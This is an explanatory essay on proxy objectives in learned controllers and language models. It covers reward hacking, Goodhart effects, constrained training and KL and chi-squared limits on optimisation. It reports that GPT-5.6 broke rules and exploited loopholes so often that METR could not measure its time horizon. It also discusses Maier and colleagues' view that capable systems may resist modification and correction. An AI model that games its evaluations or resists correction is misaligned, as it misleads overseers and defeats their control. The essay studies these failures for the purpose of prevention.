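METR measures a model's ability by its 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when the model completes it half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR usually counts an attempt as a failure if the model breaks the rules or uses a loophole. GPT-5.6's horizon was 11.3 hours under that rule, and over 270 hours when METR counted the rule-breaking and loophole attempts as successes. Excluding those attempts removed the data for several long tasks and gave a horizon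 of 71 hours, with a confidence interval that R&D World reports as 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust.

It was easy to predict that models could cheat, because a test of the finished work does not check how the model produced it. METR already had a rule for scoring cheating, but that rule would not have let anyone predict what form the cheating would take or how much there would be.

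The range from 11.3 to 270 hours does not meet the second condition, because METR applied all three rules to the same attempts. The choice of rule changed only the measurement, not the model's behaviour. A proper test of whether the objective matters would be to train otherwise identical models with and without a grader that catches loopholes, then compare how often they cheat. The evaluation also does not directly concern any of the three failures. It shows that exploitation can make a proxy useless for measuring ability, which is a problem for forecasting later failures from capability scores.

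### A correct reward with the wrong generalisation

A controller can behave as if it had been trained on a bad proxy even when its reward was correct. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past obstacles to reach a coin. They rewarded the agent for reaching the coin, which was what they wanted it to do. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When they moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, often missing the coin.

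When further agents were trained with the coin at a random place in 2, 3, 6 or 11 per cent of levels, they ignored it less often as the percentage rose, even though the reward stayed the same. The training levels therefore caused this failure, and no correction to the reward could have removed it.

Someone who looked at the levels could still have foreseen the problem, because the coin was always on the right and the agent could not learn the difference between "reach the coin" and "go right". It is harder to predict which of the two an agent will learn. In a maze experiment, Koch and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow gem, then tested it with a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always went to the star. Neither the reward nor the training mazes favoured colour over shape, so the outcome depended on tendencies of the network and its training that nobody had written down.

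The same could happen in a phone network. Suppose an operator rewards a controller for delivered data, fully accounting for interruptions, but trains it only where the station with the strongest signal is also the least busy. The controller may learn to choose stations by signal strength, and would then crowd phones onto busy stations elsewhere. An investigator might blame the reward, but rewriting it would not change this behaviour.

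Maier and colleagues count a limited training sample as a second source of mis-specification, because the sample defines the objective for only some of the situations the system will meet. CoinRun supports the argument under that wider definition. But a forecaster can then no longer identify the proxy from the reward function alone, and has to examine the training data as well.

### Weak baselines

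A failure counts against learning or its objective only in comparison with another method that could do the same job. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration*, show how much the choice of comparison matters. They retested three well-known learned controllers for computer clusters, including an autoscaler that decides how many copies of a service to run. When its measurements arrived ten seconds late, the autoscaler beat the simple threshold rule supplied with its simulator by 965 cost units. When they changed only the comparator, to a rule equivalent to the standard autoscaler in Kubernetes, a widely used cluster manager, the advantage fell to 23 units.

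The Kubernetes rule ignores small deviations and waits before it removes copies, which are both forms of hysteresis. The rule supplied with the simulator did neither. Most of the apparent benefit of learning under delay therefore came from comparing the learned controller with a rule that lacked these ordinary safeguards. With no delay, the Kubernetes rule was cheaper than the learned controller.

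This study is also a rare test of forecasts made in advance. Khilji and colleagues registered nine predictions that the learned controllers would degrade more than their comparators under late measurements, heavy-tailed workloads or deliberately corrupted inputs. Seven of the nine predictions failed. They caution that this does not prove the controllers are robust, because in some tests the comparator collapsed first. One verdict reversed when the size of the disturbance changed, and another depended on whether the controller kept learning during the test.

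The nine predictions were about disturbances. Khilji and colleagues list service targets used as proxy rewards among the likely causes of trouble, but did not test them. Most of the predictions failed, even though each followed from a plausible mechanism already documented elsewhere, so the result is still a reason for caution about the proxy argument. There is no comparable test for churn, boundary instability or tail concentration, where the evidence is mainly explanations written after the failures.

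### Organisational causes

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) argue that accounts of AI accidents focus too much on technical design. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to identify a person crossing outside a crosswalk, and the operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review operators' behaviour on the road but rarely did, and American accident investigators attributed the crash to the company's "inadequate safety culture". In a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, the software did not distinguish a white lorry from the sky, and the investigators named the driver's over-reliance on the automation as one of the key causes.

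Raji and Dobbe point out that both companies were in effect testing unfinished products in public, so these systems "were *expected* to fail". The failures were predictable in the sense that the product was known to be immature, but this prediction did not depend on a proxy. Better supervision of the same software might have prevented the deaths.

A failure can have causes in both the organisation and the objective. The Tesla system judged whether drivers were paying attention from their handling of the steering wheel, which investigators found ineffective. This was a mis-specified proxy, although no optimiser was maximising it. In the health-risk case, choosing cost as the target was an industry habit. An actuarial society had compared ten leading algorithms by how well they predicted cost, so a developer who predicted illness instead would have looked worse. Changing the target reduced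 the bias, and developers might have done so sooner if the industry had evaluated algorithms differently.

However, the two explanations imply different repairs. If Uber had given its software a better objective and kept the same supervision, the next unfamiliar situation could have ended the same way.

### Whether the breaking point can be located in advance

Even when an objective is at fault, operators may not know how far they can safely optimise it. Maier and colleagues argue that, for general-purpose AI, nobody can know before optimisation begins at what point further gains on the proxy will start to reduce true value.

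1. A trained system almost never fully satisfies its objective, because the model is limited, the data are finite and the search is imperfect.
2. Perfect training would still leave a gap, because nobody can write down everything that developers and users want.
3. By El-Mhamdi and Hoang's theorem and later work, the effect of strong optimisation depends on the tail of this gap.
4. Nobody can check that tail, so nobody knows where the breaking point lies.
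5. Optimisation without a limit may therefore cross it. In systems that act on their own, the result may be resistance to correction and an irreversible loss of control.

Maier and colleagues make a small mistake in the first step that helps their case. They split the shortfall into three errors and assume that none can be negative. The error from imperfect search can be negative, because a search that stops early may avoid fitting chance patterns in the training data and so perform better in use. The step still holds because the total cannot be negative, but stopping early looks somewhat better than their account implies.

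The fourth step rules out forecasting when failure will begin. It also weakens the claim that failure will occur at all, since an unknown tail may be thin. But forecasting the kind of failure does not require any knowledge of tails. Anyone could derive the direction of the health algorithm's bias from the target and the known gap in spending.

The fourth step is also too strong for many systems. People may still be able to recognise a goal that nobody can write down. Obermeyer and colleagues had no complete definition of health, yet a count of chronic conditions was enough to expose the problem. An operator who keeps checking true performance on a sample of cases can notice the decline soon after it starts.

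This reply has limits. If an operator samples 300 decisions and finds no serious failure, the true failure rate could still be about 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. True value can also drop abruptly as a system becomes more capable, and then the last sample before the drop gives no warning. If the first serious failure cannot be undone, noticing it afterwards does not help.

Whether a limit on optimisation follows depends on what lies beyond the breaking point. Suppose true value rises by 1 for each unit of pressure, up to a maximum of 10 units. The breaking point is equally likely to be anywhere in that range, and crossing it wipes out the gains and costs a further L. The expected value of stopping at pressure x is then

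x(1 − x/10) − L·x/10,

which is highest at x = 5 − L/2. With L = 4 the operator should stop at 3, and with L of 10 or more it should not optimise at all. An operator can therefore justify a limit without knowing where the breaking point is. But the right limit depends heavily on beliefs that the argument does not supply. If there is an even chance that no breaking point exists, the best place to stop with L = 4 moves from 3 to 8.

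Maier and colleagues conclude that a limit is necessary. The example supports them for a system whose failure would be irreversible and very harmful, provided that such a failure is reasonably likely. They think it is, partly because they expect capable systems to tend to preserve themselves and resist modification whatever their goals, though they acknowledge that some philosophers dispute that this is inevitable. In a short summary of the paper, Maier and Maier recommend being "very cautious about pushing optimization too far". Their argument supports this advice better than it supports the conclusion that a limit is necessary.

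The case for a fixed limit is weaker for a phone network. Its operator can try a more heavily optimised policy in a few cells, measure delivered data and dropped connections, and restore the old policy the same day. If the new policy is past the breaking point, some customers get poor service for a few hours, and the operator learns roughly where that point is.

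## Writing omitted costs and limits into the objective

Designers who forecast a failure by identifying what a proxy omits also learn what to add to the objective. The phone controller's reward left out the interruption at each handover, the margin before a link fails, and service at the edge of the cell, so the operator can add all three.

### The phone controller's objective, rewritten

For each phone in each second, let R be the data rate, and let s be 1 if the phone has just changed station and 0 otherwise. Let h be the length of the interruption in seconds, and m the margin, which is how many more decibels of signal the phone could lose before the link fails. The old objective was the average of R over all phones and seconds. The new objective is to maximise the average of

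R(1 − h·s) − w·max(0, m₀ − m),

on the condition that the worst-served 5 per cent of phones receive at least f megabits per second on average.

The factor (1 − h·s) subtracts the data lost at each handover, which prevents churn. The w term lowers the score for each decibel the margin is below m₀, so a policy that stays on a fading link scores lower even before the link breaks. The floor f rules out any policy that raises the average by abandoning a few phones. The table applies both objectives to the earlier examples, with h = 0.1, w = 0.2, m₀ = 10 and f = 4.

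| Failure | Policy | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Churn | Switch every second | 11 | 9.9 |
| Churn | Stay on A | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Boundary instability | Stay on A, 2 decibels from failure | 6 | 4.4 |
| Boundary instability | Move to B, with ample margin | 5 | 5 |
| Tail concentration | Cut off the five edge phones | 9.98 | Not allowed |
| Tail concentration | Keep serving them | 9.75 | 9.75 |

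Under the new objective, switching every second remains the better policy when each interruption lasts 20 milliseconds. The objective also leaves some phones with thin margins where they are. The phone on A should move only when its margin falls below 5 decibels, because the penalty then exceeds the 1 megabit per second it gains by staying.

The operator can measure h, and should use the duration of each handover, because the controller that Kalntis and colleagues tested did far worse on delay when it counted slow and fast handovers the same. The values of w and m₀ are harder to set because they depend on how suddenly the signal drops and how much a broken link harms the user. To set the floor f, the operator has to decide what service every customer should get.

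### Penalties and constraints

If breaking a rule gains a controller 10 and the penalty is 8, each violation nets 2, so a well-trained controller will break the rule at every opportunity. This is the right result if a violation does 8 of harm, but the objective is mis-specified if the designer chose 8 because it looked large. A penalty of 12 would stop these violations, but it would fail if a more capable controller found a way to gain 15 from breaking the rule.

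A constraint sets how much violation is allowed, rather than how much reward to deduct for it. It suits cases where the designer knows what level is tolerable but not the right deduction. The deduction for an interruption follows from the data it loses, because the reward counts data. Leaving five people without a connection has no such natural deduction, so the phone objective sets a minimum for the worst-served phones.

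### Constrained Markov decision processes

The learning problem described at the start is called a Markov decision process. The constrained version adds one or more costs. Let C_j(π) be the expected total of cost j under policy π, and d_j its limit. The task is to

maximise J(π), subject to C_j(π) ≤ d_j for every j.

The usual approach combines the return and the limits in one expression, the Lagrangian:

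L(π, λ) = J(π) − Σ λ_j (C_j(π) − d_j).

Each λ_j is a multiplier, a penalty rate that is never negative. Training repeats three steps:

1. Hold the multipliers fixed and improve the policy on L. This is ordinary reinforcement learning with the costs, weighted by their multipliers, subtracted from the reward.
2. Run the policy and estimate each cost C_j(π).
3. Replace each λ_j with max(0, λ_j + η(C_j(π) − d_j)), where η is a step size.

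A multiplier therefore rises while the controller exceeds its limit and falls while it stays below.

The floor for the worst-served phones needs some preparation, because an average over the worst cases is not a simple total of costs. If x is a phone's delivered rate over a measuring period, the average of the worst 5 per cent equals the highest value, over all choices of q, of

q − 20 × (average of max(0, q − x)).

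The trainer can charge each phone max(0, q − x) at the end of the period and adjust q along with the policy.

The following example shows how the multiplier behaves. A controller can commit one violation per step, gains 10 from each, and may do so in at most 10 per cent of steps. The trainer starts with a multiplier of 8, sets η to 1, and finds the best policy in every round. When violating and complying score the same, the controller complies.

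| Round | Multiplier | Share of opportunities taken | Next multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 100% | 8.9 |
| 2 | 8.9 | 100% | 9.8 |
| 3 | 9.8 | 100% | 10.7 |
| 4 | 10.7 | 0% | 10.6 |
| 11 | 10.0 | 0% | 9.9 |
| 12 | 9.9 | 100% | 10.8 |

The controller then complies for nine rounds, violates for one, and repeats this cycle indefinitely. The multiplier stays near the right value, about 10, but the policy never settles. Averaged over many rounds, the violation rate is 10 per cent, as required, yet no single round produces a policy with that rate. If the trainer stops at round 12, the operator receives a controller that breaks the rule whenever it can. A smaller η would not help, because this is again the corner problem of linear objectives, and any multiplier below 10 makes full violation the best policy. If each further violation gained less than the one before, the policy would change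 gradually and the multiplier could settle.

Even when training converges, a limit on average cost is a weak guarantee because a few episodes can account for all the cost, as in Tetteh and Fleming's example. Similarly, a controller could meet an average limit on dropped connections while all of them occur on the same few streets. To address this, the designer can set a separate limit for each group of users or limit the conditional value at risk (CVaR).

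Some limits are infeasible. If every available policy violates the constraint in at least 20 per cent of steps and the limit is 10 per cent, the multiplier rises by at least 0.1 each round indefinitely. The reward counts for less and less, until the controller does little except reduce violations, and it still misses the limit. Something similar may have happened to Tetteh and Fleming's navigating robots, whose return fell towards zero while their worst episodes stayed unsafe. An engineer can check for this before the main training run by training a controller on the cost alone. If that controller cannot meet the limit, raising the penalty for another controller is unlikely to help.

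In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) prove a result about a related method. They give each requirement a weight and train a model on the weighted losses. They then multiply each weight by exp(η × violation) and rescale, so that the next model's training concentrates more on the requirements the last model met worst. The final system picks one of the trained models at random for each episode. In the example above, picking at random among nine compliant policies and one violating policy would give a system that violates 10 per cent of the time.

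Their proof shows that the mixture meets every training requirement with high probability. It assumes that a single model could meet all of them with some slack, which excludes infeasible limits, and that every training run comes close to the best result for its weights. For ten requirements, a usable slack of 0.1 on losses between 0 and 1, and 95 per cent confidence, the formula for the number of runs gives about 17,000. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

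### Auditing published rewards

Engineers can test an objective before training on it. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) propose eight checks and apply them to rewards from 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. They studied ten of these in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers, and could calculate whole-trip scores for nine.

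| Question | What they found |
|---|---|
| Does the reward pay for a way of driving instead of an outcome? | 13 of 19 clearly did, and 2 more arguably |
| Does it rank trips as people would? | 7 of 9 ranked crashing halfway above staying parked |
| Does it accept more risk than people would? | None of 9 required safer driving than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old's |
| Can a controller earn reward through a loophole? | No catastrophic case, but one reward kept cars in the centre of a track at the expense of a better line |
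| Does it omit an outcome that matters? | No count given |
| Does it count the same outcome twice? | No count given |
| Did the designers adjust it until the controller behaved well? | All 8 teams that described their process had done so |
| Does the publication describe the whole problem? | 1 of 10 did |

Knox and colleagues treat failing any of the first four checks as a fault in the reward, and failing any of the others as a warning. One of the nine rewards in the risk comparison was for a racing video game, so real-world safety is the wrong standard for it. The counts describe research papers and are not direct evidence about cars in service.

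The risk check converts a penalty into a crash rate. Suppose a reward gives 1 point per kilometre on a 10-kilometre trip and deducts 8 for a crash. A crash halfway scores −3, staying parked scores 0 and finishing scores 10, so the reward ranks the three outcomes correctly. But three completed trips offset ten crashes, so a car that crashes once every 8 kilometres scores the same as one that stays parked. For a reward of this form, the break-even distance in kilometres equals the penalty in points, so requiring 100,000 kilometres between crashes takes a penalty of 100,000. Even under the most cautious reward that Knox and colleagues examined, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their estimate for drunk teenagers would have scored at least as well as one that stayed parked.

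Designers may worry that such a large penalty will teach a controller early in training to stay parked. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the controller improves.

Knox and colleagues' warning about rewarding a way of driving also applies to remedies for churn. One of the 19 publications penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. The switching cost in the phone objective avoids this fault because it penalises only the loss of data. The margin term has the fault because users care about dropped connections, and on a street where the signal hardly varies, the term could move a phone off a good station without benefit. The operator could penalise dropped connections instead, but they may be too rare in training for the controller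 to learn from. Knox and colleagues recommend defining such learning aids separately from the true reward and reporting the score on each, which would show whether the margin term was making service worse.

Adjusting the reward until the controller behaves well may explain why the published rewards had no glaring loopholes. It may also fit the reward to one training algorithm and one test environment, with unknown effects elsewhere.

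Three years later, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive method for validating driving rewards other than these manual checks. It describes them as hard to apply, since nobody can check every road situation to see whether a reward encourages bad behaviour. It proposes starting from software that automatically generates critical driving scenarios. Hè and colleagues similarly search for conditions in which network controllers do badly, but they test the trained controller, not the reward.

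### Rules for revising targets

A limit can also go out of date. A floor of 4 megabits per second may become too low if the operator adds a base station, or infeasible if a new housing estate doubles the load. Nguy (2026), in *Allostatic Control Systems*, studies controllers in which a fast loop tracks the current target and a slow loop determines whether the target should move. In a preregistered test, he evaluated rules that let the target move only when enough evidence had accumulated.

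The task was to set an alarm threshold. The system received a score for each case and raised an alarm if the score was above the threshold. The penalty was 1 for a false alarm and 2 for a missed case. Over 4,000 decisions, the share of true cases went from 35 per cent to 15, then to 65, and back to 35. The correct answers arrived about 50 decisions late on average, and a quarter never arrived.

The rules grouped decisions into batches of 50. The slow loop could not use a batch until 70 per cent of its answers had arrived. It had to take the oldest batch first, use each batch only once, and discard any batch 300 decisions after that batch ended. The comparison system adjusted its threshold by the same formula but used the most recent answers. Nguy had predicted that the rules would lower the cost by at least 3 per cent. The rules raised it by 1.5 per cent and did worse in 71 of 100 paired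 runs.

| Condition | Fixed threshold | Adjusted without the rules | Adjusted under the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow changes (the registered test) | 74.8 | 74.8 | 75.9 |
| No change | 73.2 | 73.6 | 73.6 |
| Change every 100 decisions | 74.9 | 75.8 | 75.4 |
| Scores carry no information | 682.0 | 688.0 | 695.8 |

The figures are costs per 1,000 decisions. The rules did slightly better than free adjustment when conditions changed rapidly, but a fixed threshold did better than the rules in all four conditions. When Nguy changed the cost of a missed case to 1 or 4 without resetting the fixed threshold, both adaptive systems did better than the fixed one, but the rules did worse than free adjustment.

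Timing probably explains much of the result. A typical batch did not qualify until 200 decisions after it began, and 16 per cent of batches could never qualify because too many answers were missing. After the first change, the threshold failed to get close to its new best value within 1,000 decisions in 94 of 100 runs with the rules and 81 without them. Nguy calculated that a system given immediate notice of each change, and moving in equally small steps, would have cut the cost by 5 per cent. A delay of 100 decisions reduced that saving to 1.6 per cent, and a delay of 150 removed it. The experiment tested the rules together, so it does not show which one caused the harm. It also did not involve a physical system whose state depended on earlier actions.

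Nguy also proposes testing the evidence itself by asking whether a nearby target would have served better. If the edge phones fall below their floor because an antenna is broken, lowering the floor would help nobody, and the operator should repair the antenna. This advice seems sound regardless of the experiment's results on batches.

*Dynamic Objective Selection with Safeguards and LLM Oversight for Financial Decision-Making* (Sakurai, Ogawa and colleagues, 2026) restricts revision further, to a choice among three preset investment objectives. Its system returns to a cautious default when it is unsure which is best. Without that safeguard, its score for choosing well was 0.519, slightly below the 0.524 of always using the default. With the safeguard it reached 0.563, but this was the best of five settings compared on the same 61 dates. The objective also changed at 46 per cent of the dates,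 so the selector may itself have a churn problem. The scores are doubtful because a selector with perfect hindsight should score 1 by the paper's definition, but the paper gives it 0.615.

### Tested rule changes in network defence

An operator can also leave the targets alone and revise the rules that surround a learned policy. Jamshidi, Shahabi and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent LLM Governance for Safe Two-Timescale Reinforcement Learning in SDN-IoT Defense*, do this for simulated networks in which a central controller tells the switches how to handle traffic. A learned policy at each switch decides whether to allow, report, copy, slow, drop or quarantine suspicious traffic. Strong measures load the central controller, whose backlog in the next step is

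max(0, backlog + new requests − capacity).

When requests exceed capacity, the queue grows and later defensive measures take effect late. An objective that counts only detected attacks omits this cost.

The surrounding rules forbid the heaviest actions when the backlog is high. In one recorded case, with 41 requests waiting, the system slowed traffic instead of dropping it, and the queue fell to 39. A language model periodically proposes changes to these rules and to the reward weights, but cannot alter the learned policies directly. Ordinary code then compares the old and new rules under simulated attacks. It keeps the old rules if a change breaks a hard safety limit, or if it worsens detection, controller load or the 95th percentile of network delay by more than a set tolerance.

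The system accepted 11 of 25 proposed changes. On average, accepted changes raised the detection score by 0.006 and delay by 0.12 milliseconds, while rejected changes lowered the score by 0.028 and raised delay by 2.14 milliseconds. Jamshidi and colleagues present this difference as statistically significant, but the system used these same measures to decide which changes to accept, so some difference was bound to appear. The 14 rejections are more informative because they show how often the language model's proposals would have done harm in the simulated attacks or broken a safety limit.

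The overall benefit is less certain. In the abstract, Jamshidi and colleagues report that severe overloads fell from 11.6 to 2.3 per cent of episodes. They also claim a 9.1 per cent gain in detection over an unconstrained learned policy, but the scores in the results, 0.785 and 0.773, give a gain of 1.6 per cent. Their stated aim is to maximise CVaR, but they train the policies on a weighted reward with penalties for signs of overload. They leave a comparison with simpler ways of revising the rules to future work, so the value of the language model is unknown.

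### When the added terms are proxies too

A sceptic can object that each new term is another proxy with its own gaps. Suppose the operator in the phone example calculates the floor over connected phones only. Five edge phones at 3 megabits per second fall below the floor of 4, but if the controller disconnects them, the remaining phones meet it easily. Counting a disconnected phone as zero closes this gap, but the operator has to anticipate the problem.

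The objection is correct, but an added term still helps if it reduces the proxy's errors on policies that the controller can reach. The experiments of Pan and colleagues offer modest support, because proxies with the wrong weights did harm less often than those that replaced a quantity or measured it too narrowly. A rough penalty for interruptions is therefore probably better than none. However, each added term brings another weight that can be wrong, and overlapping terms can penalise one outcome twice, as when a driving reward counts both collisions and repair bills.

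### Judging success on withheld measures

An operator still needs a way to discover what the longer objective leaves out. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose treating this as a generalisation problem. Machine-learning engineers routinely test a model on examples withheld from training, and under this proposal they would also withhold whole requirements. Each requirement has its own measure, set of situations and threshold. A system earns no extra credit for exceeding a threshold, so better driving on empty roads cannot make up for hitting rare obstacles. For the phone network, the operator might train on delivered data and dropped links, and withhold repeat calls within a minute, stalled videos and complaints by street.

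Their simplest test accepts a system only if it passes every withheld requirement in a random sample. Suppose the operator wants to reject any controller that misses more than 5 per cent of all requirements by more than 0.1, on measures scaled from 0 to 1. With 35 fresh examples per requirement, the test detects a miss of that size at least half the time. Such a controller then has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing a sample of 120 requirements. Lowering the tolerated share from 5 to 1 per cent raises the number of requirements needed to 600. Examples are often easy to get, but writing 600 distinct requirements for a phone network would take a lot of work, and near-duplicates would add little.

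The guarantee covers only the population of requirements from which the operator draws the sample. If nobody thought to include requirements about interruptions, testing on the withheld requirements will not reveal churn. The guarantee also weights requirements by their share of that population, so a controller that fails only on emergency calls could pass if few requirements concern them. A requirement about emergency calls should therefore be a separate hard limit. The theory does not yet explain when a system that meets its training requirements will meet others, a question Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open.

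Obermeyer and colleagues nevertheless exposed a real fault with one well-chosen withheld measure rather than hundreds. They judged the health-risk algorithm on chronic illness, which its developer had not trained it to predict, and found that it was biased.

The measures lose this value when reused. The guarantee assumes the operator finalised the controller before drawing the test requirements. An operator who sees the stalled videos, adjusts the objective and runs the same test again has begun to design for that test, just as the driving researchers adjusted their rewards until the results looked right. The operator needs to test the next controller on requirements that played no part in its design.

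## Limiting how hard the system optimises

A withheld measure can show that a proxy is wrong without showing where. The operator then does not know which penalty to add to the objective, but can still limit how far training moves the controller from a trusted reference policy. Methods for doing this measure the departure differently, so they protect against different errors.

### The KL penalty

The most common method is the KL penalty from Gans's three-outcome example. The trainer maximises

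E[U] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where U is the proxy score, π₀ is the reference policy and β sets the penalty for departing from it. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give this as the standard objective for training language models on human preferences.

The penalty gives a guarantee if the proxy's error in a single decision always lies between 0 and some limit B. The average error can then rise by at most B√(KL/2), so any gain in proxy score beyond that amount is real. Suppose each handover loses 1.1 megabits that the proxy ignores, so B is 1.1, and the reference policy switches in 10 per cent of decisions. If the new policy switches in 12 per cent, the divergence is 0.002 and the bound is 0.036 megabits per decision, while the error rises by 0.022. If it switches in 50 per cent, the bound is 0.56 and the error rises by 0.44. The operator has to know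 B, but not which decisions the proxy gets wrong.

A KL limit gives little protection against errors that are already common under the reference policy. If the reference produces a certain kind of output with probability p, a policy that produces only that kind must have a KL divergence from the reference of at least ln(1/p). This minimum is 13.8 for an exploit that the reference produces once in a million attempts. A language model that already pads one answer in five can pad every answer at a divergence of only 1.6. Wang and colleagues give excessive length as an example of the most common kind of exploit in language models.

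### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study proxies whose error has no upper limit. They prove that if the proxy score has a heavy tail under the reference policy, then for any average score, however high, and any KL divergence from the reference, however small, some policy achieves that score within that divergence. Such a policy copies the reference almost all the time and very occasionally produces an output with an enormous score.

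Suppose a policy behaves like the reference, except that once in every t decisions it produces an output with an error above t. Under the two error distributions compared earlier, which both have a mean of 0.1, the policy's average error is about 1.6 for the heavy-tailed one and 1.1 for the exponential one, almost regardless of t.

| Threshold t | KL divergence, heavy-tailed error | KL divergence, exponential error |
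|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.13 | 9.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | 10.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.0022 | 10.0 |

With the heavy-tailed error, the divergence shrinks towards zero as t grows. A policy can therefore produce such outputs often enough to reach any average score while staying within a tight limit on divergence. The true value hardly changes. If it always lies between 0 and 1, a policy that departs from the reference once in 10,000 decisions can change its average by at most 0.0001. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, because the score rises without bound while the true value ends up no higher than the reference's.

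They also prove that the problem disappears if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value. In that case, the best policy's true value rises without limit as β shrinks, provided the true value has no upper limit. The proxy is U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. The best policy multiplies each output's starting probability by exp(U/β), which equals exp(V/β) × exp(X/β). When V and X are independent, the second factor does not affect the distribution of V, so the policy favours valuable outputs exactly as strongly as it would under a perfect proxy with the same β.

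The policy wastes some of its permitted KL divergence on raising the error, X, rather than the true value, V. If V and X are normal with equal variance, half of the divergence goes to raising X, and the policy gains only 71 per cent as much true value as it would with a perfect proxy at the same total divergence.

The decline that Gao and colleagues observed suggests that these assumptions do not always hold, and Kwa and colleagues think that the independence assumption fails in practice.

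They also examined the tails of the score distributions from two reward models, which are networks that score text in place of a human judge. The smaller was built on a language model with 1.4 billion parameters, and the larger had 7 billion. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of random text, and the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores looked roughly normal for the smaller model on random text and for the larger one on the chat model's text. The larger model's scores on random text had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, but were still consistent with a light tail.

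Kwa and colleagues then searched for text to which the larger model gave exceptionally high scores. A policy that produced the best example in 1 per cent of its answers would have a divergence of 13.35 and raise the average score by less than 0.03. Keeping only the best of every 1.7 million or so ordinary answers would have the same divergence and raise the score far more. These models therefore showed no sign of the extreme scores that catastrophic Goodhart requires. But the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts. The tests also measured the tail of the score rather than that of the error, so they suggest but do not prove that the error's tail is light.

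The theorem also shows only that harmful low-divergence policies exist, and training might not find them. With a fixed β, Kwa and colleagues expect it is more likely that the score and the divergence both grow large. They are more concerned about training that holds the divergence at a set level. To make a rare exploit more extreme without increasing the divergence, a policy must either use the exploit less often or give up some quality in its ordinary answers. Once the average score is very high, giving up quality lowers it less than using the exploit less often would.

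An upper limit on the score prevents catastrophic Goodhart, and the phone network's error already has such a limit. A cap is less suitable when the true value is itself heavy-tailed, because it hides differences between good and exceptional outcomes.

### Limiting the situations a controller visits

When a controller acts repeatedly, small changes in its actions can add up to a large change in its situation. Suppose a reference policy moves a valve one notch up or down with equal probability, and a new policy moves it up 55 per cent of the time. The KL divergence is only 0.005 per decision. After 400 decisions, the new policy has raised the valve by 40 notches on average, which is twice the standard deviation under the reference.

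*Correlated Proxies* describes a simulated insulin-dosing policy that usually gave slightly less insulin than the reference policy. Each decision stayed close to the reference, but the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range. The paper proves that almost no limit on action probabilities alone can give a general guarantee about true reward, so it limits how often the controller visits each state and takes each action there.

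The method uses a different definition of reward hacking from Skalse and colleagues'. A proxy must have a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the reference policy achieves. Under this definition, a proxy can be badly wrong in situations that the reference policy never visits. The definition excludes rewards that were never reasonable stand-ins, such as the true reward with its sign reversed.

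To measure departure, the paper uses the chi-squared divergence, written χ². For each state and action, it takes the ratio of the new policy's frequency to the reference's. It then averages these ratios over the new policy's visits and subtracts 1. With each gain measured in standard deviations under the reference, the paper proves that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

The three-outcome example from Gans shows how this works. The correlation there is 0.88, and the bound gives the following minimum true values.

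| β | KL divergence | χ² divergence | Guaranteed true value | Actual true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0.743 | 0.743 |
| 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.824 | 0.857 |
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 2.89 | 0.782 | 0.784 |
| 0.001 | 3.91 | 49 | 0.370 | 0.400 |

An operator who knew only the correlation, the proxy scores and the spread of true values could tell that β = 0.05 guarantees an improvement and β = 0.001 does not. The χ² divergence grows much faster than the KL divergence when a policy concentrates on something rare, such as Gans's third outcome. Limiting it also rules out the policies in the heavy-tail example, whose KL divergence at t = 1,000 is 0.018 but whose χ² divergence is about 125,000. This protection requires the error to have finite variance, which some heavy-tailed distributions lack.

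The guarantee is positive only if the proxy gain divided by √χ² exceeds √(1 − r²). If r is the cosine of the angle between the two rewards, √(1 − r²) is the sine of that angle, so this condition resembles the stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues. Both rules require some knowledge of how wrong the proxy is. To estimate r, an operator needs true rewards for a sample of the reference's behaviour. The bound gives no protection if the new policy does something that the reference never does, because χ² is then infinite.

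*Correlated Proxies* tests the method on traffic, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and a language model. χ² over visited situations is hard to calculate, so the method estimates it from the output of a second network trained to tell the two policies' situations apart. The table gives the median true reward (higher is better), with traffic and glucose figures in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Epidemic | Glucose | Language model |
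|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy with no limit | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| Proxy with KL limit on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Proxy with χ² limit on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tested |

With no limit, every controller did worse than its reference. The χ² limit prevented this in all four tests. A KL limit on actions achieved little in the epidemic and glucose tests, but worked nearly as well as χ² for the language model. A language model that answers once and stops does not change its later situations, so limiting its actions is the same as limiting the situations it visits.

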